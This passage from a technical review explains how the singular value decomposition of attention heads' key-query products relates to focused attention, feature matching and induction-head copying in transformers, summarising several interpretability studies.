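Their interventions show that changing the key weights can change how focused attention is. They measured focus by entropy, which is zero when a token puts all its attention on one position and highest when it attends to all positions equally. Every 100 training steps, they shrank all but the 32 largest singular values of W_K and then rescaled the matrix. Average entropy was 2.08, compared with 2.19 without intervention. Regularly restoring the original spectrum of W_K raised it to 2.29. The rescaling complicates the interpretation because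 it strengthens the 32 remaining directions, and the scores did vary more. The most focused attention, with an entropy of 1.74, came from models that started with identical W_Q and W_K and whose W_K the researchers later rotated once. The score tables of these models had a slightly higher effective rank than those of untouched models, so attention can become more focused without its scores depending on fewer directions.

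### A theory of where outliers come from

*Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) derives the spectrum expected after training in a much simpler setting. The model is a single head that uses the same matrix W for queries and keys, so its key-query product is proportional to W W^T. Its inputs are short sequences of independent Gaussian vectors. A hidden matrix S_0 and some noise determine the correct attention pattern, and the head learns to reproduce either this pattern or the resulting mixture of tokens. Training minimises the squared error plus weight decay, and the number of examples grows with the square of the token dimension.

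The learned product then has the same spectrum as

η ReLU(S_0 + δZ − εI).

Here Z is a symmetric matrix of random noise, I is the identity matrix, and ReLU replaces negative eigenvalues with zero. The number δ measures the noise that remains because the training set is finite, ε reflects weight decay, and η rescales the result.

Suppose S_0 has eigenvalues of 3 and 0.5, with the rest zero, and η is 1. With δ = 1, the noise fills a band from −2 to 2. The stronger direction produces an outlier at 3.33, while the weaker one is hidden in the band. If ε is 1.5, the outlier moves to 1.83, the top of the band becomes a small bulk between 0 and 0.5, and everything else becomes zero, leaving a low-rank matrix with one outlier. With more data, δ might fall to 0.2 and ε to 0.3. The weaker direction then also produces an outlier, at 0.28, above a bulk that ends at 0.1. The head therefore learns strong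 directions first and weaker ones when there is enough data.

In this theory, each outlier corresponds to a direction of S_0 that the head has learned, and the remaining bulk is noise. Simulations with the Adam optimiser, at token dimensions of 100 to 400, match the predicted spectra and errors well. Boncoraglio and colleagues present their main results as claims with a proof sketch, and the analysis of isolated outliers also depends on a conjecture.

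The explanation of low rank probably carries over best to real models. Weight decay penalises the squared entries of W_Q and W_K. For a given M, the smallest total penalty is twice the sum of M's singular values. A penalty on this sum can push weak components to zero, whereas a penalty on the squared entries of M would only shrink them. In the simulations, training the two factors also gave lower error than training their product directly, even though direct training allows more matrices.

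The match with large transformers is only qualitative, and the empirical studies that Boncoraglio and colleagues cite mostly concern W_Q and W_K separately. W W^T has no negative eigenvalues, while O'Desky found that half the nonzero eigenvalues of the symmetric part were negative in every trained head he checked. A head with tied weights gives a pair of tokens the same score in both directions, so it cannot represent the one-way match of an induction head. Because the Gaussian inputs vary equally in every direction, a component's strength is a good measure of its importance. Strength was clearly not a good measure in RoBERTa-base, where cutting components by singular value did far more damage than cutting them by actual use. The claim that the bulk is pure noise also conflicts with the finding by Staats and colleagues that removing smaller singular values from Pythia's query and key matrices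 still did some harm.

### What concentration does to attention

A concentrated spectrum does not necessarily produce focused attention, because attention also depends on the absolute size of the components, which measures of spectral shape remove. For example, if u and v are unit vectors, M = s u v^T has only one component, so its participation ratio is 1 whether s is 0.1 or 10. Suppose the current token is x = u and there are two earlier tokens, one equal to v and the other at right angles to v. Without the usual scaling, their attention weights are 0.52 and 0.48 if s = 0.1, but the first token gets more than 99.9 percent if s = 10.

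Conversely, attention can be concentrated even when all the components are equally strong. For example, if M is a large multiple of the identity matrix and the tokens are all at right angles to each other, every token attends almost entirely to itself.

Bao, Hataya and Karakida (2024) studied a case close to the identity matrix in *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates*. "Concentrates" here means that the eigenvalues of M cluster around one nonzero value, not that a few of them dominate. They modelled text as a random walk, replaced softmax with a piecewise linear function, and asked which positions would affect learning. If the eigenvalues have a nonzero mean and a small variance, only a few positions do, which they call localised attention. If the mean is near zero, positions contribute about equally.

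Localised attention in this sense can still have high entropy. Bao and colleagues trained one-layer models with a penalty that kept the eigenvalues small and their sum near a fixed value. A stronger penalty led to higher attention entropy and better predictions. The condition is hard to meet in a model with many narrow heads. If M is a 768 × 768 matrix of rank 64, at least 704 of its eigenvalues are zero, so even if the rest are equal, the standard deviation of all 768 is 3.3 times their mean.

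In *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup*, Qi, He and colleagues (2025) studied training failures in image transformers by omitting the usual gradual increase in learning rate at the start. In a failed run, the largest singular value of M rose to around 200,000 and attention entropy fell almost to zero. Low entropy was not always harmful. In what they call benign collapse, the attention pattern was nearly an identity matrix, so each token attended to itself and the layer reduced to a linear transformation. In malignant collapse, the pattern was sparse and low-rank, and the model usually crashed.

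To compare the two, Qi and colleagues computed the share of the total squared singular values of M held by its s largest components,

SEC(s) = (s_1² + … + s_s²) / (s_1² + … + s_r²).

Fewer than ten components accounted for nearly all of the total in crashed models, while the total was spread much more evenly in successful models and in benign collapse. According to their theorem, malignant collapse is likely if M has only a few dominant, very large singular values and the token vectors themselves lie in a low-dimensional space, so concentration in M is only part of the explanation.

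To prevent the crashes, they limited how much each update could increase a weight matrix's largest singular value, typically to about half a percent. Models trained this way without a warmup performed about as well as models trained with one. This supports the idea that rapid growth causes the crashes, but the limit applies to weight matrices generally, so the result does not isolate the effect of concentration in M.

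### Why spectral shape does not identify copying

A head with a few dominant components is not necessarily a copying head. Copying requires the head to pick out a particular earlier token, but sharply focused attention often has nothing to do with the content of the token it selects. Many heads put much of their attention on the first token of a text whatever that token is, a pattern known as an attention sink. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, cite a model in which the first token received 46.7 percent of attention on average. They found that such sinks can produce outliers in the covariance of the attention output. These outliers come from activations on particular texts, so they are not direct evidence about the spectrum of M, but they show that a clear spectral spike can reflect a sink.

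Even when a head selects a token for its content, it may be helping to recall a fact, as in the earlier example of attention to "France". Whether the head recalls or copies depends on what the attended position contains and how the output-value product transforms it, and neither affects the singular values of M.

The singular values don't determine what a head matches. Rotating all the query directions u_i in one way and all the key directions v_i in another changes what the head matches but leaves every singular value the same. A head that attended to the word after an earlier occurrence of the current one might now attend to commas. The participation ratio, like any other measure that uses only the singular values, is identical for the two heads.

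Training could still produce a statistical link between spectral shape and copying, though not necessarily in the expected direction. If a head has to match each of 50 unrelated words with its own earlier occurrence, and the words' directions are at right angles to one another, the head needs about 50 components of similar strength. A head that attends to any country name might need only one. Heads that do general-purpose copying could therefore have flatter spectra than heads that support factual recall.

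Researchers can still group heads by the shape of their spectra, which requires no text and takes little compute even for large models. These groups could help them choose which heads to examine first. To test whether a group is related to copying, they would need to remove its heads and compare the effect on repeated random text with the effect on factual questions whose answers are not in the prompt.

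## What individual components encode

Researchers who want to know what a head matches have to examine the directions, because the singular values do not determine it. They look for components whose query direction u_i and key direction v_i each correspond to a feature a person can name, such as "fruit" or "second item in the list". It is not obvious that such components should exist, because the decomposition makes all of a head's query directions perpendicular to one another, while the features a model learns can lie at any angle.

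### Similar patches and surrounding context

Components are easiest to inspect in image models. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and treats each patch as a token, so a researcher can colour every patch by how much of u_i and v_i it contains. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) did this for each component, using the eight photographs where the product of the two amounts was largest. In DINO, a model trained without labels, one component matched animal faces with eyes, noses and mouths. Another matched the lower part of a car with its upper part and wheels, and a third matched objects held in the hand, such as a fish, with the person holding them. These photographs show each component at its clearest, and the pattern may be less clear in ordinary images. Pan and colleagues also did not test whether removing a component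 changed attention.

Their broader result does not require labeling what each component encodes. For each component, they measured the cosine between u_i and v_i, which is close to 1 if patches attend to similar patches and close to 0 if they attend to unrelated ones. They then averaged the cosines within each layer, weighted by singular value. In most of their 16 models, the average was high in early layers and fell in later ones. They interpret this as a change from grouping the parts of an object to gathering context from other objects and the background.

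The training objective affects the pattern. Similarity rose again in the last few layers of several models, including DINO and SimMIM, which learns by filling in masked patches. SimMIM no longer showed this rise after fine-tuning on image classification. Part of the similarity arises because all the patch vectors in these models point in somewhat similar directions, but the trend remained after Pan and colleagues accounted for this.

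Weighting by singular value treats large components as more important, which the experiments on RoBERTa-base give reason to doubt. But Pan and colleagues also measured attention directly, on 2,001 images each containing one odd object among several similar ones. In most models, patches in early layers attended mainly to the same kind of object, and attention to other objects and the background grew with depth.

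### How many components a head uses at once

For language models, much of the evidence comes from the indirect-object task. A typical prompt is "Anna and Tom left the office, and Tom gave the keys to", which the model should complete with "Anna". Earlier work on GPT-2 small identified the heads involved. A duplicate-token head detects that "Tom" has occurred before, inhibition heads pass on a signal to avoid that name, and name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it. The model therefore copies its answer from the prompt, but finding which name to copy requires more than literal repetition.

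Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, ran 256 such prompts and split each head's score into its 64 component contributions. They looked only at cases where a head gave more than half its attention to one token other than the first. They then set aside the largest group of contributions whose sum was zero or less, treating it as noise. Usually 20 or fewer contributions remained, often just two or three.

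The number of components a head used depended on its function. The previous-token head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero) mainly used one, as one might expect if it only has to recognise an adjacent position. The inhibition head 8.6 repeatedly used the same six or so. The duplicate-token head 3.0, which has to compare the identities of two tokens, used a broad set. When these heads were not attending strongly to a token, they used a different set of components, which was also consistent across prompts.

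A small count is weaker evidence than it appears, because it can arise by chance. If the 64 contributions were random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation 1, their sum would have a standard deviation of 8. When the sum was about 8, the four or five largest contributions would usually be enough to account for it.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* later used a better control, comparing real components with randomly rotated ones that have the same singular values. Instead of the raw score, it measures the attended token's score minus the average score of the other tokens, which removes anything that softmax would ignore. In Pythia-160M, the real components' contributions to this difference became concentrated in a few components during training. This concentration disappeared after random rotation, so it depends on the components' particular directions and cannot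 be explained by a few large singular values. The largest contributions often came from components with some of the smallest singular values. In the heads studied, one to four components typically accounted for the difference, although some heads used more.

Franco and Crovella also tested whether these directions affect the model's answer. They took the output of an earlier head and removed only the part along the directions a later head was using. For almost every connection they tested, this weakened the model's preference for the right name, and adding a second copy of that part strengthened it. The changes were small; when they altered only the input to the later head, the cosine between the residual vectors before and after was generally above 0.999.

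Establishing what the directions mean is harder. For the name-mover head 9.9, the size of a token's vector in the space of the selected key directions cleanly separated names from other words. This category is learned, and it helps determine which word the head copies from the prompt.

### When a component should match a feature

The strongest evidence that components correspond to features comes from a small artificial model in which both can be observed directly. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* builds each token as a sum of features with random strengths. Training adjusts the feature directions so that the model can recover the strengths, and simultaneously adjusts M to reproduce a chosen attention pattern.

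With 20 features in 10 dimensions and no attention head, the features formed ten pairs of opposite directions. The researchers then added a head that had to attend whenever the current token contained feature A and the earlier token contained feature B. M developed one large singular value, with its query direction along A and its key direction along B, and the other features became perpendicular to both. In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to match 20 pairs. Each pair got its own component, and the singular values followed the order of importance the researchers had set.

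A theorem describes the case of one pair when the features are fixed. Let x_1 be the feature that matters in the current token and y_1 the one that matters in the earlier token. Let C_X be the sum of x_i x_i^T over all the features that can occur in the current token, and define C_Y in the same way for the earlier token. After training, M has a single component, with

u proportional to C_X^-1 x_1 and v proportional to C_Y^-1 y_1.

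If the features are spread evenly in all directions, C_X and C_Y are multiples of the identity matrix, so u and v point exactly along the two features. Otherwise they can point elsewhere. Take a plane with just two query features, x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (1, 1)/√2, which are 45 degrees apart. Then

C_X = [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] and C_X^-1 x_1 = (1, −1).

This direction is at right angles to x_2, so the presence of x_2 has no effect on it, but it is 45 degrees away from x_1. The component detects x_1 perfectly, but a researcher who used u as an estimate of x_1 would get the direction wrong. Multiplying u by C_X corrects the error but requires knowing how the features are distributed.

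In the theorem's informal statement, the head should attend exactly when both features are present. The proof takes the target attention from a matrix that already has the two features' directions as its singular vectors. The theorem therefore establishes that training recovers this matrix and no other, but it does not explain why a head in a real model would have such a target.

A second theorem covers features that are spread almost evenly. Its guarantee applies only if a measure of unevenness, the same on both sides, is below about 0.21. The researchers estimated this measure in GPT-2 from a published dictionary of 24,576 features and got values between 10 and 55, depending on the layer. To test that range, they froze the small model's features, stretched them by similar amounts and trained only the head. The average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. This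 is encouraging, but they stretched the features along only one direction at a time, and GPT-2's unevenness may be more complicated.

Heads also have limited capacity. When a head of dimension 5 had up to ten pairs to match, it kept separate components for the most important pairs and combined the least important ones on its smallest component, so it could confuse those with each other. In a version of the model with rotary encoding, the components of M_0 still lined up with the features, including one pair whose match was meant to depend on distance.

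None of these experiments compares a singular vector with a known feature in a real language model. The tests on Pythia and GPT-2 check whether few components contribute at a time. Alignment would cause this, but other explanations are possible.

### A space for positions in a list

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found directions with a clearer meaning by studying how the inhibition heads of GPT-2 small influence the name-mover head 9.9. The components they identified belong to the output-value products of the inhibition heads. They did not split the key-query product of head 9.9, which reads the output of those heads, into components.

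To find the connection, they used the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had proposed for measuring how strongly one head's output feeds into a later head. If B is the matrix that writes and A the matrix that reads, the score is

‖AB‖ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖),

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. For whole heads, the score was too noisy to identify even the known connections. Computing it separately for each component of the writing head gave a much clearer result. In head 8.6, one component scored five standard deviations above the average.

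Deleting the highest-scoring component of a single inhibition head generally weakened the inhibition by 7 to 14 percent, although deleting it from head 7.3 alone had little effect. In another test, the researchers kept only one component in each inhibition head and measured inhibition as head 9.9's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. This difference was about 0.7 in the intact model, 0.3 when they kept each head's highest-scoring component, and 0.04 when they kept the component with the largest singular value.

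The signal encodes position. Merullo and colleagues replaced the whole output of an inhibition head with a multiple of one fixed direction, so the output could carry no information about the names. The sign and size of the multiple determined whether head 9.9 avoided the first name or the second, regardless of what the names were. They also swapped only the parts of the vectors along these directions between nearly identical prompts. This removed 97.5 percent of the model's preference for the right name and reversed its choice in 35 percent of cases.

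In a test with longer lists, the prompt mentions several objects to buy, repeats all but one of them in a different order, and stops where the missing object should come. Changing one component could direct head 9.9 only to the first or last object, but changing three together could direct it to any object. Each position in the list had its own region in the three-dimensional space defined by these components. The regions narrowed as objects were added and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

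This crowding may explain part of the model's difficulty with long lists. Moving the three components into the region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64 to 86 percent with three objects, and gains of over 20 percent were common. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51 percent, roughly what the unmodified model achieved with four. But the researchers chose the region using the position of the correct answer, which gave the model information it had failed to compute. The gains show that head 9.9 can use a position signal supplied to it.

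### Categories and bindings in larger models

Another approach starts with a feature that the researcher has already defined and looks for it in queries and keys. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, applied it to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. For the category "fruit", it works as follows:

1. Collect queries q from prompts that ask for the fruit in a list.
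2. Average the product q k^T over keys k that belong to fruits, and separately over keys that belong to other items.
3. Subtract the second average from the first and compute the singular value decomposition of the difference.
4. Count how many singular values are needed to account for 99 percent of the total squared singular values. This number is the rank of the feature.

The resulting directions depend on activations as well as weights, so they are not components of M. They also depend on how the researcher defines a match. In small trained heads with known variables, the method recovered the right ranks as long as the head had enough dimensions for all the variables. When the head had too few dimensions, the variables became mixed.

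In the Llama heads that select list items by category, each of the five categories tested had rank 1. Lee and colleagues swapped the keys of a correct item and an incorrect item within the five-dimensional space of these categories, leaving the rest of the keys unchanged. This moved part of the attention to the incorrect item, much more than a swap in a random five-dimensional space did. Some attention stayed on the correct item, so these heads also use other information.

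The same researchers studied binding, the association of one thing in a prompt with another. Their prompts put nine objects in nine labelled boxes and then asked which box held one of them, such as the jam. A head can find the right label by order, attending to the second box because the jam was the second object mentioned, or by identity, attending to the box associated with "jam". The subspace for order had a rank of 2 or 3, and the one for identity had a rank of 9 or 10. Swapping keys in either subspace moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping them in both moved most of it.

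Information about order and category comes from different sources. "Jam" is a food in almost any prompt, so its position along a food direction depends mainly on what the model learned in training. Whether the jam comes second depends only on the prompt, so shuffling the list can change it. The list positions that Merullo and colleagues found also depend only on the prompt. Binding by identity depends on both, since the prompt determines which box goes with the jam and training determines how the model represents jam as distinct from a pen.

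All of these directions are in the weights, so training produced the ones for order as well as the ones for food. In every case, the head selects a token that is already in the prompt. If a model picks "apple" from a list because a component matches fruit, it uses learned knowledge to choose the word, but it still copies the word from the prompt. Finding a learned category in M is therefore not evidence that the answer itself came from the weights.

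Lee and colleagues can also divide a single score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and a remainder. In their example, the remainder was visible for many tokens. The division depends on the coordinates of the queries and keys, because it removes orthogonal directions, and the compensating changes to W_Q and W_K described earlier do not preserve orthogonality. The exact rank of a feature does not depend on the coordinates. Rotary encoding, which Llama and Qwen use, reduces the ambiguity in the coordinates but does not remove it.

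Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic, who studied the Aunt Sally prompt, use features learned from activations in place of singular vectors. If the current token is a sum of features f_i with strengths a_i, and the earlier token is a sum of features g_j with strengths b_j, the score is

x^T M y = sum over all i and j of a_i b_j (f_i^T M g_j).

With a dictionary of features, each term refers to a pair of features that researchers may already have interpreted, and the features need not be at right angles. But someone must first train the dictionary, which is large and reconstructs activations imperfectly, and there can be far more pairs of features than components. Singular vectors need no dictionary, but researchers have to find out what each one means. If features and singular vectors were perfectly aligned, the two methods would give the same terms.

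### Labelling components automatically

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, from September 2026, extends its key-and-lock comparison to whole heads, treating each head as a channel gated by its singular vectors. The researchers took the three largest components of each of the 512 heads in Llama 3.2-1B and had a language model describe the text that activates each direction. They scored each description by how well it predicted which other passages would activate the same direction.

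In layer 11, head 25, the second component matched words for festivals with words for holidays and seasonal events. When "pumpkin" followed "Halloween", the head attended from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", and setting the second component's singular value to zero weakened this attention. The main directions of the head's output-value product concerned Christmas and Halloween. The head's largest component had an unrelated description, involving phrases such as "from" followed by a place name, so a single label for the whole head would have missed one of these functions.

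Many descriptions scored well above the chance level of 0.143, but this is weak evidence of what the components encode, because the same labelling method also produces convincing descriptions of random directions. The researchers acknowledge this and rely on their deletion experiments instead. Many other directions scored zero, perhaps because they have grammatical or positional functions that are hard to describe with examples of text, or because they have no simple meaning. Selecting the three largest components could also leave out the ones a head uses most, since small components often contributed in Pythia.

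The study also links components to how informative a word is. The researchers put 800 words into 150 questions and measured how much each word changed the model's answers. Names of famous people had larger effects than common words. Across heads, the more informative words tended to lie further along the largest key directions and along the directions that control how much a head copies from a token. The strongest components may therefore partly reflect a general preference for specific words, as well as the match that a label describes.

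### Comparing whole subspaces

Some connections between heads may involve too many directions for any single component to stand out. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) compare the entire space that one head writes to with the entire space that a later head reads from. They argue that the composition score can mislead because it weights directions by their singular values.

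Suppose an earlier head writes along two directions with strengths 10 and 1, and a later head reads along two directions with strengths 10 and 1. The heads share exactly one direction. If it is the strong direction of both, the composition score is 100/101, or about 0.99. If it is the weak direction of both, the score is 1/101, or about 0.01, even though the overlap between the spaces is the same.

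The projection kernel does not use the strengths. It finds the pair of directions, one from each space, with the smallest angle between them, then the next pair at right angles to the first, and so on, and adds up the squared cosines of these angles. For two GPT-2 heads, the sum is 64 if the spaces are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random spaces of this size would average 64²/768, or about 5.3.

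In a two-layer model, the kernel was large for both of the previous-token heads paired with the strongest induction head, and small for the other pairs shown. The composition score picked out only one of these two connections and was noisier. In GPT-2 small, the two measures ranked head pairs similarly overall, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but among pairs in the top 3 percent on either measure, the correlations fell to between −0.25 and 0.19. Yamagiwa and colleagues take this as evidence that the measures differ on the pairs that matter most, but part of the drop comes from the selection, because excluding pairs that score low on both measures weakens any correlation. A more useful finding is that the kernel's strongest links joined heads with known roles in the indirect-object task more often than the composition score's did.

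The kernel compares an earlier head's output with either the queries or the keys of a later head, but never with both at once, so it contains no information about which query direction M matches with which key direction.

For literal copying, the projection kernel gives high values to connections from previous-token heads, including 4.11, to induction heads. But when Merullo and colleagues examined the connection from head 4.11 to the keys of the induction head 5.5, no single component stood out. This is probably because an induction head has to match thousands of different words, which, as noted earlier, takes many components of similar strength. The same explanation fits head 3.0. It uses many components because comparing the identities of two tokens takes a large space, but the result of the comparison fits into a small one. Merullo and colleagues found that just two directions of the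 head's output separate repeated tokens from new ones.

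## How leading directions support copying from the prompt

An induction head can find the word to copy only after an earlier head has moved information about the preceding word. The two heads connect through the product of two matrices, the later head's key-query product M and the earlier head's output-value product. Researchers have measured how well the leading directions of these matrices line up and how removing the shared directions affects copying. These experiments come closest to linking the components of M to copied answers.

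### The circuit as matrix algebra

For the earlier sequence "red cup blue hat red", let e_red, e_cup and so on be the words' initial residual-stream vectors. Let P be the output-value product of a previous-token head in the first layer, and M the key-query product of an induction head in the second layer.

1. The previous-token head attends from "cup" to "red" and adds P e_red at "cup", so the vector there becomes e_cup + P e_red. In the same way, "blue" receives P e_cup and "hat" receives P e_blue.
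2. At the second "red", the induction head compares e_red with each of these vectors. (This leaves out what the first layer adds at the second "red" itself.) The score for "cup" is e_red^T M e_cup + e_red^T (M P) e_red.

The second term of the score, e_a^T (M P) e_b, does the matching, so it should be large when a and b are the same word and small otherwise. For example, it should be large at "cup", where the stored word is "red", and small at "blue", where the term is e_red^T (M P) e_cup. If the word vectors have length one and lie at right angles to each other, setting M P = λI, where I is the identity matrix, makes the term exactly λ for a match and zero otherwise. With λ = 5 after scaling, and all other terms zero, "cup" gets about 97 percent of the attention.

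In a real model, M P cannot equal λI, because its rank is at most the head dimension. In GPT-2 small, it can at best equal λ times a projection onto 64 of the 768 dimensions, which is still enough for copying. If the word vectors point in random directions, a word's match with itself is then about 64/768 of λ, while its match with a different word is typically about 8/768 of λ, positive or negative. The ratio between the two is the square root of the number of dimensions in the projection, which is why general-purpose copying needs many components of similar strength.

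The singular value decomposition shows what has to line up. If P has strengths t_j, write directions a_j and read directions b_j, then

M P = sum over all i and j of s_i t_j (v_i · a_j) u_i b_j^T.

For this to resemble λI, the key directions v_i of the induction head must overlap the write directions a_j of the previous-token head. Where they overlap, the query direction u_i must also point the same way as the read direction b_j. If only the key and write directions line up, the induction head still responds to what the previous-token head wrote, but it might match "red" with "hat".

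Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to check the full match, because λI has only positive eigenvalues when λ is positive. In every induction head of a small two-layer model, the key-query term that passes through the previous-token head had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues. They had first noticed these heads because of their strong connection to the previous-token head, but a strong connection could also have had negative eigenvalues.

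The algebra changes a little when the current position has no word to match. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studies masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks anywhere in a text. In these models, first-layer heads add information about a neighbouring word at both the blank and the source position, and M matches the two. The matrix that should resemble λI is now P^T M P. In the induction heads studied, the term with this matrix contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the attention score, and every other term contributed less than 2.4.

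### Alignment appears when a small model learns to copy

Song, Xu and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained about the smallest model that can form this circuit. It had two attention layers with one head each, a 64-dimensional residual stream and no MLP layers. Each training sequence contained 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 64, some much more common than others. A segment of 10 to 19 random tokens appeared twice, with random tokens around both copies. They also tested the model on out-of-distribution sequences, in which all tokens were equally common and the repeated segment had 25 tokens.

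They followed two measures of the connection between the layers:

- The diagonal score is the average diagonal entry of M P minus the average of all its entries, divided by the standard deviation of all its entries. It is high when M P resembles λI.
- The subspace matching score compares the space of the ten strongest key directions of M with the space of the ten strongest write directions of P. It is the largest cosine between a direction in one space and a direction in the other.

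At first the model learned only which tokens were common, which lowered its error on sequences like those in training but not on the others. Near step 2,000, its error on both kinds of sequence fell abruptly as both scores jumped. By the end of training, the first head attended to the previous token even in completely random sequences. A single-layer model learned only the token frequencies in 20,000 steps.

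A high subspace score is weaker evidence than it seems, because two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space already contain a pair of directions with a cosine of roughly 0.7, and one shared direction is enough to raise the score to 1. The sudden change in the score is more informative than its level. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern when they averaged over all ten directions, and when they used 5, 15 or 20. The diagonal score is better evidence of copying than the subspace score because it also depends on the query directions.

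The model used rotary encoding, and these measurements use M at distance zero. Repeating them at distances of 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens made no significant difference. Using distance zero should also be reasonable for induction heads in larger models, because Bento found their key-query products to be among the least sensitive to distance.

In a further experiment, Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool instead of generating new ones each time. A model could then memorise the segments and continue a familiar one from its weights. As the pool shrank from 1,000 segments to 750, models needed more training steps to learn the copying rule. With fewer than about 740 segments, they failed to learn it within 20,000 steps, though they could still memorise the segments, especially when the pool was small.

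With a pool of 1,000, the alignment measures developed much as they had with unlimited segments, but with a pool of 100 they looked very different. In this small setting, the leading directions therefore help distinguish a model that copies from one that has memorised. However, the comparison is between separately trained models and requires P as well as M. It does not distinguish copied answers from memorised ones within a single model that can do both.

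### A shared subspace in large models

Song and colleagues propose that the many previous-token heads and induction heads in a large model share a low-dimensional space, the bridge subspace, rather than each pair using its own directions. The earlier heads write into this subspace, and the key-query products of the later heads read from it. They tested this in GPT-2 and larger open models, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Pythia models. To identify the two types of head, they showed each model a random block of 25 tokens twice and ranked all heads by how much attention they gave to the previous token or to the token to be copied.

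In one test, the researchers selected the heads with the highest diagonal scores, on average nine previous-token heads and seven induction heads per model. Permuting M among the selected induction heads only mildly lowered the probability of the right token when the model repeated a random sequence, while replacing each M with one from outside the group lowered it much more. Permuting and replacing the output-value products of the previous-token heads gave the same pattern.

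The large drop is unsurprising, because there is no reason to expect a random head's M to perform induction. The mild effect of shuffling within the group is more interesting, because it means these heads are nearly interchangeable, even across layers. But this is partly because the researchers had kept only heads that already matched well.

Some of the interchangeability may also come from grouped-query attention, since heads that share keys have to read from the same space. The six selected induction heads in Mistral-7B come from only two key-sharing groups. Heads in GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B do not share keys, so this explanation does not apply to those models.

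A second test changed the subspace itself:

1. Stack the M matrices of the selected induction heads and compute the singular value decomposition of the stack.
2. Take the r strongest directions on the key side as the columns of a matrix V. They span the bridge subspace.
3. In the "keep" condition, replace M with M V V^T, so that the head can use only the part of each earlier token's vector that lies in the subspace.
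4. In the "remove" condition, replace M with M (I − V V^T), so that the head can use everything except that part.

The researchers made these changes in the 25 percent of heads with the highest induction scores. They set r to 50 in GPT-2 and to about one twentieth of the residual stream's width in the other models, such as 200 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-2-7B. Removing the subspace greatly reduced copying accuracy, while keeping only the subspace reduced it mildly.

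The "keep" result is the stronger evidence for sharing. Ten GPT-2 heads with 64 key directions each could together read from as many as 640 dimensions, yet keeping 50 dimensions preserved most of the copying in 36 heads. This result concerns the combined M matrices of many heads, so it does not imply that the largest component of any one head is responsible for copying.

### Whether the subspace is specific to copying

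Song and colleagues obtained similar results on three other tasks: continuing a list of lower-case words in capitals, the indirect-object task, and classifying objects after seeing examples. In all three, the model has to find information in the prompt. They did not apply the projections to ordinary fact recall, such as completing "The capital of France is" without an answer in the prompt. The experiments therefore show that copying needs the bridge subspace, but they don't show that the subspace is used only for copying. Heads that recall a fact also have to find its subject in the prompt, so they might use some of the same directions.

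A fair test would apply the same edit to factual questions and compare how much performance drops. It would also have to edit more heads, because the edited quarter was chosen for its induction scores, and fact recall could survive the edit if other heads perform it.

Directions important for copying may well matter for other things too. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) computed the composition score for every pair of heads in seven models and showed that the square of this score is a weighted average of squared cosines. When the later head reads through its keys, each cosine is between one of its key directions and one of the earlier head's write directions, and the weight is the product of the two directions' shares of the squared singular values. For randomly oriented heads in a stream of width d, the average is exactly 1/d.

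In GPT-2 small, head 4.11, a previous-token head, had the strongest connection to the keys of all five induction heads. Wang found this from the weights alone, which supports the account of the copying circuit. However, 55 percent of all head pairs in the model had key-side connections at least two standard deviations above chance. Above-chance alignment is therefore common in trained models and is not in itself a sign of copying. Song and colleagues' comparison with other pairs of trained heads is a better control than a comparison with random matrices.

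Wang also grouped GPT-2's heads by the strength of their connections, and one group of 30 contained all five induction heads. He measured copying by how much the model's loss fell between the first and second appearance of a random sequence. Replacing the outputs of the 30 heads with their averages eliminated 94.7 percent of this improvement, compared with a median of 1.9 percent for similar groups of randomly chosen heads. Averaging only the induction heads eliminated 60.8 percent, so the circuit extends well beyond the heads identifiable by their behaviour.

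He then looked for the directions in the residual stream that the model's attention heads use most, and chose the two most closely related to position. Deleting these two directions at every layer eliminated 82 to 96 percent of copying in six models, while deleting two random directions had almost no effect in most of them. But the deletion also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, raising their loss by 1.3 to 9.7 nats. Even in GPT-2 small, where the loss rose by 1.6 nats, the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell about fivefold. In Pythia-2.8B, copying stopped because the model had largely stopped working. Its loss rose by 9.7 nats, which is nearly as large as the entire loss of a model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens (about 10.8 nats).

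This intervention was much harsher than the one by Song and colleagues because it changed the input to every part of the model. Still, it shows why a loss of copying is hard to interpret without measuring what else was lost.

### Ordinary words and invented symbols

Song and colleagues compared tasks that rely more on training with tasks that rely more on the prompt by removing whole heads. They set the attention of the 50 strongest induction heads to zero and tested the models on two versions of the same prompts. The ordinary version of the classification task lists examples such as "baseball is sport, celery is plant, sheep is animal" and ends with an object for the model to classify. The other version replaces the category names with symbols such as "$#" and "!%", whose meanings the model can learn only from the prompt. In the indirect-object task, symbols replace people's names.

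Removing the induction heads reduced accuracy on the versions with symbols far more than removing 50 random heads did, but had little effect on the ordinary versions. Song and colleagues suggest that the models answer ordinary prompts from memorised facts but also need induction heads when the symbols are new.

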